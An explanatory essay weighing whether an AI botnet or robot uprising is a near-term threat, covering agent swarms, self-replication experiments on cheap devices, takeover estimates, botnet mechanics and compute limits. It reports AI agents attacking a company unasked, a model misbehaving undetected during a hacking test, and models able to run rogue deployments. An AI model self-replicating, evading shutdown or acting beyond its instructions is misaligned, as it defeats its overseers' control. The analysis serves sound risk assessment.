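# Whether an AI Botnet or a Robot Uprising Is a Near-Term Threat

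## What people fear, and what "near-term threat" means

An AI botnet and a robot uprising are two versions of the same fear, that many machines might act together against people faster than people could stop them. In the botnet version, AI programs break into computers across the internet and keep control of them. In the robot version, the machines have bodies. Stories of robot revolts are about a century old, but the botnet became a public dispute only on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, posted an essay urging his industry to slow down.

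In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing AI development. AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, and a swarm of AI agents under test at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He conceded that the attack hurt no one and cost little, but he worried about a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment, the gap between what its makers intended and what it pursued. He feared that in six to twelve months such agents might be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the potential damage at "hundreds of billions of dollars", with more to follow if AI grew more powerful without guardrails.

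Franzen (2026) reported the essay in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* on the day Amodei posted it, so the period runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. As of December 2026 that period has not begun, so nobody can yet judge whether the warning was right. It will be hard to judge even then, because Amodei wrote about what a swarm could be capable of doing, assuming that abilities rise and misalignment stays about where it was. An uneventful summer in 2027 would be equally consistent with his being mistaken and with such a swarm having existed but been contained by its developer.

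Anthropic came closest to a restatement on 12 October, when Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small AI models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. Such a program would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off, but it might spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), the post appeared to be the first attempt to explain how Amodei's scenario might happen.

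The experiments did not show AI spreading through badly secured gadgets, which would itself be much less than taking over the entire internet. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explained that the one model that completed the copying sequence was far too large for the cheap devices, while the models that fitted on them could not complete it. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to be able to do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. In a passage quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, they imagined several possible outcomes, including a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure hardware, a model that breaks into data centres at speed, and one that swindles people out of computing credits. Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part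 2*, appeared in November and proposes principles for AI legislation, including outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made a much larger claim in November. Speaking for himself in three lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a single person against the US military. A botnet might be a step toward that, but it is a far smaller event.

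Christiano said he had no quantitative model and no class of comparable events to derive a probability from. Estimates attributed to him have circulated anyway, and they measure different things. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported his estimate for a takeover in 2027. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarised him as giving a one in three chance that AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there were no slowdown. That estimate concerns AI's ability to overthrow the government, not the chance that it would do so. The "coin flip" in the lectures is his guess at the risk of takeover if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way.

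### The robot uprising

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word *robot*, from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. His robots are artificial workers of flesh rather than metal, made in an island factory and sold worldwide. Governments arm them as soldiers. After one of the factory's scientists alters some of them to be more like people, the robots organise and kill every human being but one. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a single computer system revolts instead of a workforce. Skynet, a defence network that the American military has entrusted with its weapons, comes to regard humanity as an enemy, starts a nuclear war and sends machines to hunt the survivors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* soon compared Amodei's botnet warning with *The Terminator* and with Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which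 humanity has outlawed thinking machines.

Both *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator* explain why the machines turn on people, but take nearly everything else for granted. Čapek's robots can do any job a human worker can, the factory has already shipped them everywhere, and a leaflet is enough to make them revolt together. Skynet starts with control of nuclear missiles and keeps factories running after a nuclear war. Audiences accept these conditions because the story needs them, but in reality they are the hard part. The usual reply to people who fear a robot uprising is that real robots fall over, run down their batteries and cannot open an unfamiliar door, which addresses those conditions but not the machines' motive.

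### Terms

A botnet is a network of computers or other devices infected with malicious software and controlled by one operator without their owners' consent. Botnets are an old and common nuisance. According to the Korea Times, they typically consist of poorly secured TV boxes, appliances and security cameras, and criminals use them to send spam, plant malware or flood a target with bogus traffic. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Criminals can use a worm to build a botnet, but they can also build one by trying default passwords on devices.

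An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a command line or a robot. A swarm is many AI agents working at once and exchanging messages. According to *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, "swarm" became the standard word for the agents in the Hugging Face incident afterwards, and people associate it with both collective intelligence and mindless destruction. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport (2026) described a swarm more plainly as a way of managing prompts, in which a program splits a job into steps and hands each step to a separate series of prompts. In an update of 1 September, he explained that this was how the standard swarms in coding tools work, and that his description had given a misleading impression of the Hugging Face attack.

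An AI botnet is a botnet that AI agents build or direct, whereas people run an ordinary botnet with fixed software. In both cases, the bots are the captured machines. Press accounts have muddled this. Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), for example, explained Amodei's botnet as a network of AI bots linked together with malware. An AI botnet does not have to involve self-replication, which means an AI system copying itself to other computers and running there without human help. The agents could stay on one rented server and send out orders. Self-replication is easiest to imagine with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

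A robot uprising means robots acting together against people in general, on no human's orders. This definition excludes three things that people confuse with an uprising. The first is a malfunction, such as a factory arm crushing a worker because a sensor failed. The arm has no target and acts alone. The second is a hijacking, in which a person takes control of someone else's robot, vehicle or device. A hundred hijacked robots might look exactly like an uprising to a bystander, but the police could end the episode by finding the hijacker. The third is a war fought with machines. It may involve thousands of armed drones, some of them autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, but it still has human commanders and human aims. All three show what robot bodies can do to people, but not that robots would or could act together on their own.

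### Four meanings of "premature"

Where nobody has attached a date to a scenario, near-term means within about three years of December 2026. Where someone has named a period, as Amodei did, that period applies. People who call either fear premature, or far-fetched, may be making any of four claims:

1. The scenario is impossible, whatever machines anyone builds.
2. The scenario is impossible with present machines.
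3. The scenario is unlikely within the stated period.
4. The scenario does not deserve attention now.

The replies to Anthropic have included something close to each. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), published three days after the essay, includes several from security practitioners. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, said that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible even for AI agents because its networks are so disparate. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argued that an AI swarm would be more expensive than an ordinary botnet, which runs on captured devices for very little, because the swarm needs models and computing power.

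The October post drew a different kind of reply, collected in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, declined to estimate the chance of AI models spreading autonomously, saying it is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, addressed how much alarm the matter deserves today, saying that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make".

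Amodei's sentence is about a swarm more capable than the one at OpenAI, so he had in effect already granted that the scenario is beyond present machines. Showing that today's agents cannot seize the internet does not contradict him. To disagree with him, a critic has to argue about how fast agents will improve, or point to an obstacle that better agents would not remove. His defenders also need more than evidence of faster progress in hacking, because that progress does not make the scenario likely if it also depends on something that is not improving.

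Probability alone does not settle whether a threat deserves attention now. Someone might give the botnet a 2% chance by September 2027 and still want to spend heavily on preventing it, because the damage would be enormous and preparations would take a long time. Someone who thinks it likely by 2029 might prefer to wait, because they expect defences designed today to be obsolete by then.

### Who is speaking

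Anthropic sells AI, and a warning that AI could soon seize the internet is also a kind of advertisement for AI's power. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that the company has confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the filing that precedes a stock-market listing in the United States. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recorded one reading of the essay, that it was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he chose to take Amodei at his word. The October post has a commercial side too, since its experiments used open-weight models, which compete with the models Anthropic charges for. But Amodei was asking for limits that would bind his own company, and he committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators even if its rivals did not.

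Several of the critics work for companies that sell security, including Dhamani and Greg Notch, chief technology officer of Expel. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who told Hürriyet Daily News that the Hugging Face hack showed negligence and not a super-capable AI going rogue, works for SentinelOne and also sits on an OpenAI advisory council. It is hard to say which way such jobs should bias anyone. Fear of a botnet would help sales, so an employee who plays down the threat gives up an easy sales argument, but that employee may also have a stake in the belief that the defences already on the market are the right ones. Sabin also found support for the warning at security companies, from a co-founder of Doppel and the head of information security at Ivanti. Martin, who found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the October post, was referring to Anthropic.

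### What would have to be true

The most useful complaint came from Notch, who called the malicious swarm far-fetched and said that anyone can invent science-fiction plots without end "if you don't have to show your predicates". That is a fair description of Amodei's essay, which moves from one break-in at one company to the whole internet in two sentences without saying how the agents would get from one to the other. But calling the swarm far-fetched doesn't identify the step that fails either, and both sides would have to show their reasoning on the same list of steps.

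For an AI botnet to take over the internet, four things would have to hold:

1. Reach. The agents would have to get into most connected machines. Any given worm or attacker can infect only a vulnerable population, which is always smaller than the total.
2. Computing power. The agents would need enough processors to run on, whether their operator rents them, steals them or finds them in the captured machines.
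3. Persistence. The botnet would have to survive owners, manufacturers, network operators and governments trying to remove it.
4. A motive or a human instigator. Either the agents would pursue such a goal unbidden or a person would set them to it.

A robot uprising would need machines that can overpower people and cope with stairs, doors and tools. These would be either humanoids, which have a head, two arms and usually two legs, or other robots with comparable dexterity, meaning they can reliably handle varied objects with hands or grippers. There would have to be enough of them, with power and spare parts, to matter against eight billion people, and machines from different manufacturers would need a way to act on one plan. The motive would also have to come from the machines, because robots following a human's orders would not be rebelling. A botnet is less demanding in this respect, since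 a criminal or a government can supply the motive.

A scenario that needs several things at once is less probable than any one of them. If each of the four botnet requirements had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be about 24%. This calculation is easy to misuse, because splitting any event into more steps can make it look improbable, and because these steps are not independent. The agents may be able to run on the machines they capture, so spreading to more machines would ease their shortage of computing power. The two scenarios also overlap, because an AI botnet that got into networked robots would be partway to bringing them under a common command.

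It is also unclear how fully the first requirement must be met for the feared damage to occur. Dhamani told Sabin that the useful question is what "take over" means operationally, and the answers vary widely. Amodei wrote of the entire internet. Hürriyet Daily News described a fear of attacks on electrical grids, water, transport and banks, and recalled the faulty update from a single security company that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in 2024. Rahul Madduluri, a Doppel co-founder quoted by Sabin, thought that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. If he is right, much of the harm could occur without control of most machines, and proof that nobody can capture the whole internet would offer limited reassurance.

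## Whether a botnet could take over the internet

Criminals have run botnets for more than twenty years, and police, network operators and researchers have measured many of them. The size of those botnets and what limited their growth are the best available evidence of how far a botnet run by AI agents could spread.

### How an ordinary botnet works

A botnet starts with infection. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, tried a short list of factory-set passwords on cameras, video recorders and routers. Conficker, a Windows worm of 2008, exploited a flaw on machines whose owners had not installed a patch Microsoft had released a month earlier. Many botnets of Android devices need no break-in. Claremont Graduate University (2025) listed three routes for one of them, BADBOX 2.0: malware already on the device when the customer buys it, malware the device downloads from the operators' server when first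 switched on, and an infected app from an unofficial store.

Home routers normally block outsiders from reaching the devices behind them. Kimwolf, a botnet that researchers first described in December 2025, got around this protection through residential proxy networks, according to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026). These networks are businesses that rent out household internet connections so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary home. Once a TV box belonged to such a network, Kimwolf's operators could use it to reach other devices in the same house.

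Infected machines then need orders. In the simplest design, they contact a server the operator controls, so anyone who seizes that server can cut off the botnet's orders. Operators have found several ways around this weakness. Conficker computed a new list of web addresses every day, and its operators could leave orders at any of them. Machines infected with Sality passed orders to each other, a design that *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) credited with the botnet's unusually long life. TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks* (2026) described a newer system, Aeternum, whose operators write orders to a public blockchain. Many independent computers keep copies of this ledger, so the police have no central server to seize.

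Botnets are best known for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which captured machines send a target so much traffic that it cannot answer genuine visitors. Renting out the machines is a steadier business. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that 316 distinct groups of attackers used suspected connections of a single proxy network, NetNut, in one week of June 2026. Operators who rent out machines need the internet to work, and they do better if device owners notice nothing. The largest criminal botnet so far may therefore not be the largest possible, because its operators were not trying to capture every machine.

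Removing a botnet usually starts with its command system. In March 2026 American authorities seized domains and servers belonging to four botnets while police in Canada and Germany went after the operators. Such a seizure leaves the malware on the devices, so removing it takes a further step. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* announced a 2024 operation in which the FBI took over the command system of a botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices and ordered the malware to disable itself. Hackers working for the Chinese state had used the botnet, and they tried to stop the FBI but failed.

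Botnets also recover after being disrupted. After an earlier operation against another proxy network, the Google Threat Intelligence Group saw operators who had lost devices stay in business by buying capacity from competitors. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported in June that the March operation had brought no improvement in DDoS attacks in Russia. Figures from Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attacks, are more encouraging. *Каждые 0,44 секунды новая атака. Cloudflare раскрыла масштабы DDoS-эпидемии* (Antipov, 2026) reported that attacks above one terabit per second on its network fell from 805 in the second quarter of 2026 to 251 in the third. Cloudflare thought the March operation might be part of the reason, but it was already seeing new botnets.

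### How large botnets get

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) counted about 65,000 infected devices in Mirai's first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. In October 2016, people using Mirai attacked Dyn, a company that directed web traffic for many large sites, and users in much of the United States and Europe lost access to Twitter, Netflix and other services for several hours. Conficker was much larger, with estimates of its peak as high as 15 million machines, but its operators did little with them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker six years after defenders had taken over the addresses it used to receive orders.

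The four botnets in the March 2026 operation were Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together they had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The Hacker News estimated that Kimwolf alone had infected over two million. Estimates for Aisuru vary more. The network operator Arelion (2026) estimated that it had infected more than 500,000 devices, while Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) gave a range of one to four million for Aisuru and its successor Kimwolf.

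Their largest attack, in November 2025, lasted 35 seconds and reached 31.4 terabits per second, nearly six times the biggest attack of 2024. Krebs on Security (2026) described attacks of this kind as able to knock nearly any target offline. They work on only one target, or a few, at a time. Arelion said that Aisuru accounted for about a third of the attack traffic on its network and that the network had absorbed hundreds of attacks a day with little disruption to customers, though the company was advertising its own protection. Some victims told American authorities that they had lost tens of thousands of dollars.

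The largest botnet of late 2026 is harder to identify. Qrator Labs, a company that defends against DDoS attacks, tracked one that grew from 1.33 million devices to 13.5 million in about a year, as TechRadar reported in the spring. ComNews' *Ботнеты снова пошли в рост* (2026) reports that the largest botnet recorded in the third quarter had only 3.56 million devices, 1.5 million more than in the second quarter and 10 million fewer than in the first. Yet StormWall, another protection company, reported a botnet of 9.4 million internet addresses in July, according to CNews' *Эксперты StormWall выявили ключевые тренды в области DDoS-атак в России* (2026). The number of addresses can differ from the number of devices, because infected devices in a household may share one address and a single device may use several in a month.

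Then on 2 November Google and its partners acted against XCPE. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reported that Google blamed a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, for the malware on more than 1.3 million TV boxes. The operation probably also cut the botnet off from over ten million other infected devices. No single operator controlled all ten million, because Videostrong sold access to several criminal businesses that also infected devices in other ways.

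Reported botnet sizes can also be totals of infections over many years. SocksEscort infected 369,000 devices over its 16 years, but according to Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* (2026), it had only about 8,000 in February 2026, shortly before authorities shut it down. Ten million devices controlled by one criminal enterprise at one time is a generous round figure for how large ordinary botnets have grown.

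The market research company IoT Analytics estimated in *State of IoT 2025* that 21.1 billion devices, not counting computers and phones, would be online by the end of 2025. A botnet of ten million devices would be 0.047% of that total. Even if the true number were half the estimate, the share would be below 0.1%. Controlling half of the 21.1 billion devices would take about a thousand botnets of that size, with no overlap.

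### Speed and the vulnerable population

The share is so small partly because a given attack works only on certain machines. The standard model of a worm's spread, which epidemiologists also use for diseases that people can catch more than once, shows what follows from that limit:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − δI

I is the number of infected machines, and dI/dt is the rate at which that number changes per day. N is the vulnerable population. β (beta) is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect in a day if all the others were uninfected. The term 1 − I/N is the share of the vulnerable population that is uninfected, so the worm spreads more slowly as it runs out of targets. δ (delta) is the rate at which people clean infected machines, so δ = 0.2 means they clean about a fifth of them per day. The model assumes that a cleaned machine can be infected again, as happened with Mirai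 when people restarted a camera without changing its password. Patching a machine, by contrast, removes it from N.

If β is larger than δ, the infection doubles every ln 2/(β − δ) days while I is small, then levels off at N(1 − δ/β). If δ is larger than β, the worm dies out.

Suppose N is ten million, the worm starts on 1,000 machines, β is 1 and δ is 0.2. The number of infected machines then doubles about every 21 hours at first. It reaches 54,000 after five days, 2.2 million after ten and 7.6 million after fifteen, then levels off at 8 million. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

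| Change | Days to reach half the final size | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 8.0 million |
| Worm spreads ten times as fast (β = 10) | 0.9 | 9.8 million |
| Vulnerable population twice as large (N = 20 million) | 12.1 | 16.0 million |
| People clean machines three times as fast (δ = 0.6) | 20.7 | 4.0 million |

A tenfold increase in speed moves the halfway point from the twelfth day to the first, but increases the final size by less than a quarter. Doubling N doubles the final size, and the worm cannot grow past N however fast it spreads. In practice a larger N would also raise β, which the table ignores, because a worm that tries addresses at random finds victims more often when there are more of them.

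The Slammer worm, which infected Microsoft's database software in January 2003, is the classic measured case. It fitted into a single small packet of data, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Nobody can clean machines that quickly, so δ was effectively zero. Slammer still infected only about 75,000 machines, because roughly that many were running the unpatched software. The worm carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone put cash machines out of action and led airlines to cancel flights.

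Slammer therefore partly supports both sides. As people who fear an AI botnet say, a worm can spread faster than people can respond. But it can infect only vulnerable machines, and the internet survived Slammer, one of the fastest worms ever measured, in 2003.

The dispute over AI is largely about whether AI agents can enlarge N faster than defenders shrink it. The agents might do this by finding flaws that nobody else knows about, and Sabin reported that hackers already use AI agents to look for such flaws. They might also choose an attack to suit each machine. An ordinary worm carries one attack or a handful, but the vulnerable population for a swarm with a thousand attacks would include every machine that at least one of them works on.

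Defenders can use AI to look for the same flaws, but someone then has to write a patch and install it. A company like Google can do this quickly, while schools, hospitals and water treatment works may need years, as Hürriyet Daily News noted. The problem is worse for household gadgets, because many manufacturers stop issuing updates soon after a sale, according to Tom's Hardware, and most owners do not know what a firmware update is. Better flaw-finding could therefore make neglected routers more dangerous even as it makes well-maintained phones safer.

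The speed of attacks relative to patching matters more than the model implies. Slammer appeared six months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. If AI agents shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack, attacks will begin before patches have reduced the number of vulnerable machines. Nobody seems to have measured how many machines AI adds to N each month, or how many it helps remove. Without those figures, there is little evidence for either forecasting a takeover of the whole internet or confidently dismissing one.

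### Diversity and shared suppliers

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks the internet's variety limits how much of it a botnet could take over. Billions of devices connect through millions of routers from different manufacturers, which run different operating systems. "There is no central switch to flip and no single operating system to compromise," he said in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*. He added that the internet's designers built it to survive the loss of any part, and that this protection works the same way against a person or an AI model. Numa Dhamani made a similar objection to Amodei, that the networks are too disparate for a single takeover. In the model, variety keeps N small for any one flaw.

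This is a good argument, and the sizes of real botnets support it. But it is based on the number of different manufacturers and operating systems, and products that look different may contain the same components. XCPE is an example. Krebs reported that the malware in Videostrong's products was also in telehealth devices, karaoke machines and digital signs, and in TV boxes that another Chinese company, Skyworth, sold under the brand MECOOL. Buying a MECOOL box instead of a Videostrong product would therefore not have avoided the malware.

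A worm that spreads through an app can reach an even wider variety of devices. Sabin reported in September 2026, citing the New York Times, that researchers at the security company Calif had used AI models to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, read private messages and spread to the victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. WeChat has about 1.4 billion monthly users, on phones from many manufacturers. Even if the worm would have worked on only a tenth of their accounts, about 140 million would have been vulnerable, roughly nine times the highest estimate for Conficker.

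The case has limits as evidence for Amodei's view. Calif's researchers built the worm with AI's help, so it does not show what agents could do alone. Controlling an account also gives an attacker much less than controlling a device, since whoever holds the account can read and send messages but cannot necessarily run programs on the phone. Tencent is WeChat's sole owner and can repair the service for everyone far sooner than anyone could repair ten million abandoned TV boxes. A flaw in a popular, well-maintained product may therefore expose a huge population for a few days, while one in neglected gadgets exposes a smaller population for years.

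An accident provides a stronger precedent for Rahul Madduluri's point about a few widely used software suppliers. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, which was less than 1% of the total and fewer devices than the XCPE operation probably affected. But CrowdStrike's customers ran its software on the machines they depended on most, while hardly anyone noticed what their XCPE-infected TV boxes were doing. Parametrix, which insures against such failures, put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

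According to Amazon, the outage at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 began when two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the address record of a database service in northern Virginia. Customers' devices played no part. Snapchat, Signal, Roblox and several banks stopped working for many of their customers, and Amazon needed about 15 hours to restore everything. Because thousands of companies relied on one region of one supplier, the failure looked to customers much like the internet being switched off, though Misra is right that nobody can do that at a single point.

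Both failures ended fairly soon because the suppliers' engineers wanted to end them and nobody was working against them. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, though technicians then had to repair many machines by hand. An attacker with the same access would not withdraw the update and might wipe the machines. But the attacker would first have to gain that access, and suppliers guard their update systems more carefully than most people guard a router.

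At least one attack through a single small supplier has spread to multinational companies. In June 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence hid destructive malware, NotPetya, in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread from Ukraine to companies such as the shipping line Maersk, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, according to *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018). This attack is the best evidence for Madduluri's view, and the hackers carried it out without help from AI agents.

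Routers of every make also use the same protocol to exchange directions for sending data, so a false announcement from one network can misdirect traffic on others, whatever equipment they own. In the first quarter of 2026, Qrator recorded seven global route leaks, in which such an announcement sends traffic astray, and one deliberate hijack, according to TechRadar. None brought down the internet. Misra's point about surviving the loss of a part holds up well here, perhaps better than his point about different manufacturers.

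### Three meanings of "take over"

Dhamani asked what "take over" would mean in practice. It could mean controlling most connected devices, stopping most online services, or causing damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei's sentence includes the first and last meanings, control of the entire internet and financial damage, as though they would occur together.

The diversity argument refutes the claim that a swarm could control most devices, at least for the six to twelve months Amodei gave. After two decades of work by people with a financial reason to expand them, botnets have reached roughly one device in 2,000. A swarm would have to infect about a thousand times as many to control half of all devices, and it would also need computing power to run on. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of technology, disagrees in principle. He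 told CBS News that AI systems could invade the internet as a foreign species invades an ecosystem and displace what lives there. But invasive species spread only where conditions suit them, and he did not say what would make most devices suitable.

Services are much more concentrated than devices, so stopping most of them is a different problem. A botnet could try to overload them. Antipov noted that one gigabit per second is enough to overload a single server without serious protection, so the 31.4 terabits per second of the record attack, divided perfectly, could have overloaded about 31,000 such servers for 35 seconds. The services that most people use have far better protection. A swarm would do better to break into several of the large cloud companies at once and keep their engineers out. The defence would then be the security of perhaps a dozen companies rather than the variety of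 millions of routers. That security might be excellent, but the diversity argument doesn't show that it is.

Diversity also doesn't rule out damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure each cost billions while affecting a tiny share of the world's devices. They make believable Madduluri's claim to Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause "many billions in damage today". But $200 billion would be about twenty times the estimate for NotPetya. An attack would have to hit many more essential companies, or disable them for much longer, to cause that much damage, and no cyberattack so far has come close. The evidence here doesn't support Amodei's figure, but it doesn't support dismissing the figure as absurd either.

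Several experts who doubt a complete takeover expect something smaller. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an incident like the one at Hugging Face could happen on a larger scale and that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". He worries about an out-of-control AI system causing an industrial accident, which he thinks could happen without the system intending any harm. For example, a system told to test a plant's security might do so by breaking it.

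Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, also doubts that agents could paralyse the internet. He could imagine them cutting off one region, by hacking a power station or by using an authorised employee's credentials to order a shutdown. Neither he nor Vardi gave a probability, so these are informed guesses about which harm is more likely. They do fit the record, in which the worst disruptions were limited in extent and came through one well-placed supplier or system. The blackout Marcus describes would not need a botnet, because one set of stolen credentials might be enough.

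## What a swarm of AI agents needs in order to run and spread

An AI agent has to run a model at every step, which uses processors and memory on some machine. The machine's owner can switch it off or charge for its use. Several sceptics think this need for computing power will keep an AI botnet small even if its agents are excellent hackers.

### The computing dilemma

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told Sabin that attackers' dependence on an AI model is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," whichever model they choose. If their agents use a commercial model, the company that runs it can watch what they do and cut them off. Attackers can avoid that monitoring by using an open-weight model, but then they have to pay for the hardware.

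John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the smartest current models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. He told CBS News that the necessary chips are also in short supply and subject to export restrictions, so agents would need human help to get many more of them. Kevin Hamlen, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the University of Texas at Dallas, said the same limit applies to criminals. He expects the danger to arrive only when criminals have had enough dedicated computing power for long enough.

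### How much memory one copy needs

A model's parameters, also called its weights, are the numbers it learned in training. A computer has to hold all of them in memory to run the model at a useful speed. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Engineers often compress parameters to half a byte each, which reduces the total to 500 GB but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The table shows how many machines of each kind it would take to hold one copy.

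| Machine | Memory | Machines needed at one byte | Machines needed at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older AI chip (Nvidia H100) | 80 GB | 13 | 7 |
| Current AI chip (Nvidia B300) | 288 GB | 4 | 2 |
| Gaming PC with a top graphics card | 32 GB | 32 | 16 |
| Home router | about 0.5 GB | 2,000 | 1,000 |

These are minimum figures, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on. One copy still fits in a single server, since manufacturers commonly put eight AI chips in each server. A company needs a massive data centre to train such a model or serve millions of customers, but not to run one copy. However, Thickstun was talking about the smartest models, and developers do not publish the sizes of those models.

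Sixteen gaming PCs in sixteen homes could in principle hold a trillion-parameter model, but they would have to exchange data over household connections for every word it produced. One such PC could run a model of about 30 billion parameters, which takes up only 15 GB at half a byte per parameter. A router has too little memory for even that model, and it needs most of what it has for its own work. Routers and cameras could relay the swarm's commands, disguise where those commands came from and flood a target with traffic, but the model would have to run on other machines.

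In Anthropic's October experiments, researchers bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). At that speed, a job of 100,000 tokens, which is not unusual for an agent, takes about three days. Smaller models can run on more types of hardware. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reported that a nine-billion-parameter model ran on eight of the nine types Anthropic tested.

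Capturing more smart devices adds little computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reported Anthropic's estimate that a network as large as Kimwolf, which has two million devices, would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips, or one chip for every 50,000 devices. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, so renting 40 would cost less than $4,000 a day. Captured devices are much more useful to an attacker for their internet connections than for their processors.

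### Cutting agents off from a company's model

AI companies do cut attackers off. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. An agent that loses access this way cannot simply take its model elsewhere. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model normally cannot read its own weights. It can copy itself only if it can reach the file that contains them, and companies guard that file.

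But Lee's argument depends on the company noticing, and thieves can make that difficult. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run AI models, and it estimated that a victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. The company running the model sees what looks like a legitimate customer, and if it closes one stolen account, the thieves can turn to the next.

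Developers have also missed misbehaviour by their own models. Anthropic disclosed an incident from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had internet access during a hacking test. The company missed the incident when it first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, and found it no earlier than August. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how four large developers use their unreleased models internally. According to Wiblin, METR concluded that AI models could already run small rogue deployments inside these companies.

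A ban does not necessarily stop attackers, because they can switch to another model. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that several had moved to open-source models after Claude's safeguards hindered them. Attackers who switch may end up with a weaker model and have to pay for hardware to run it.

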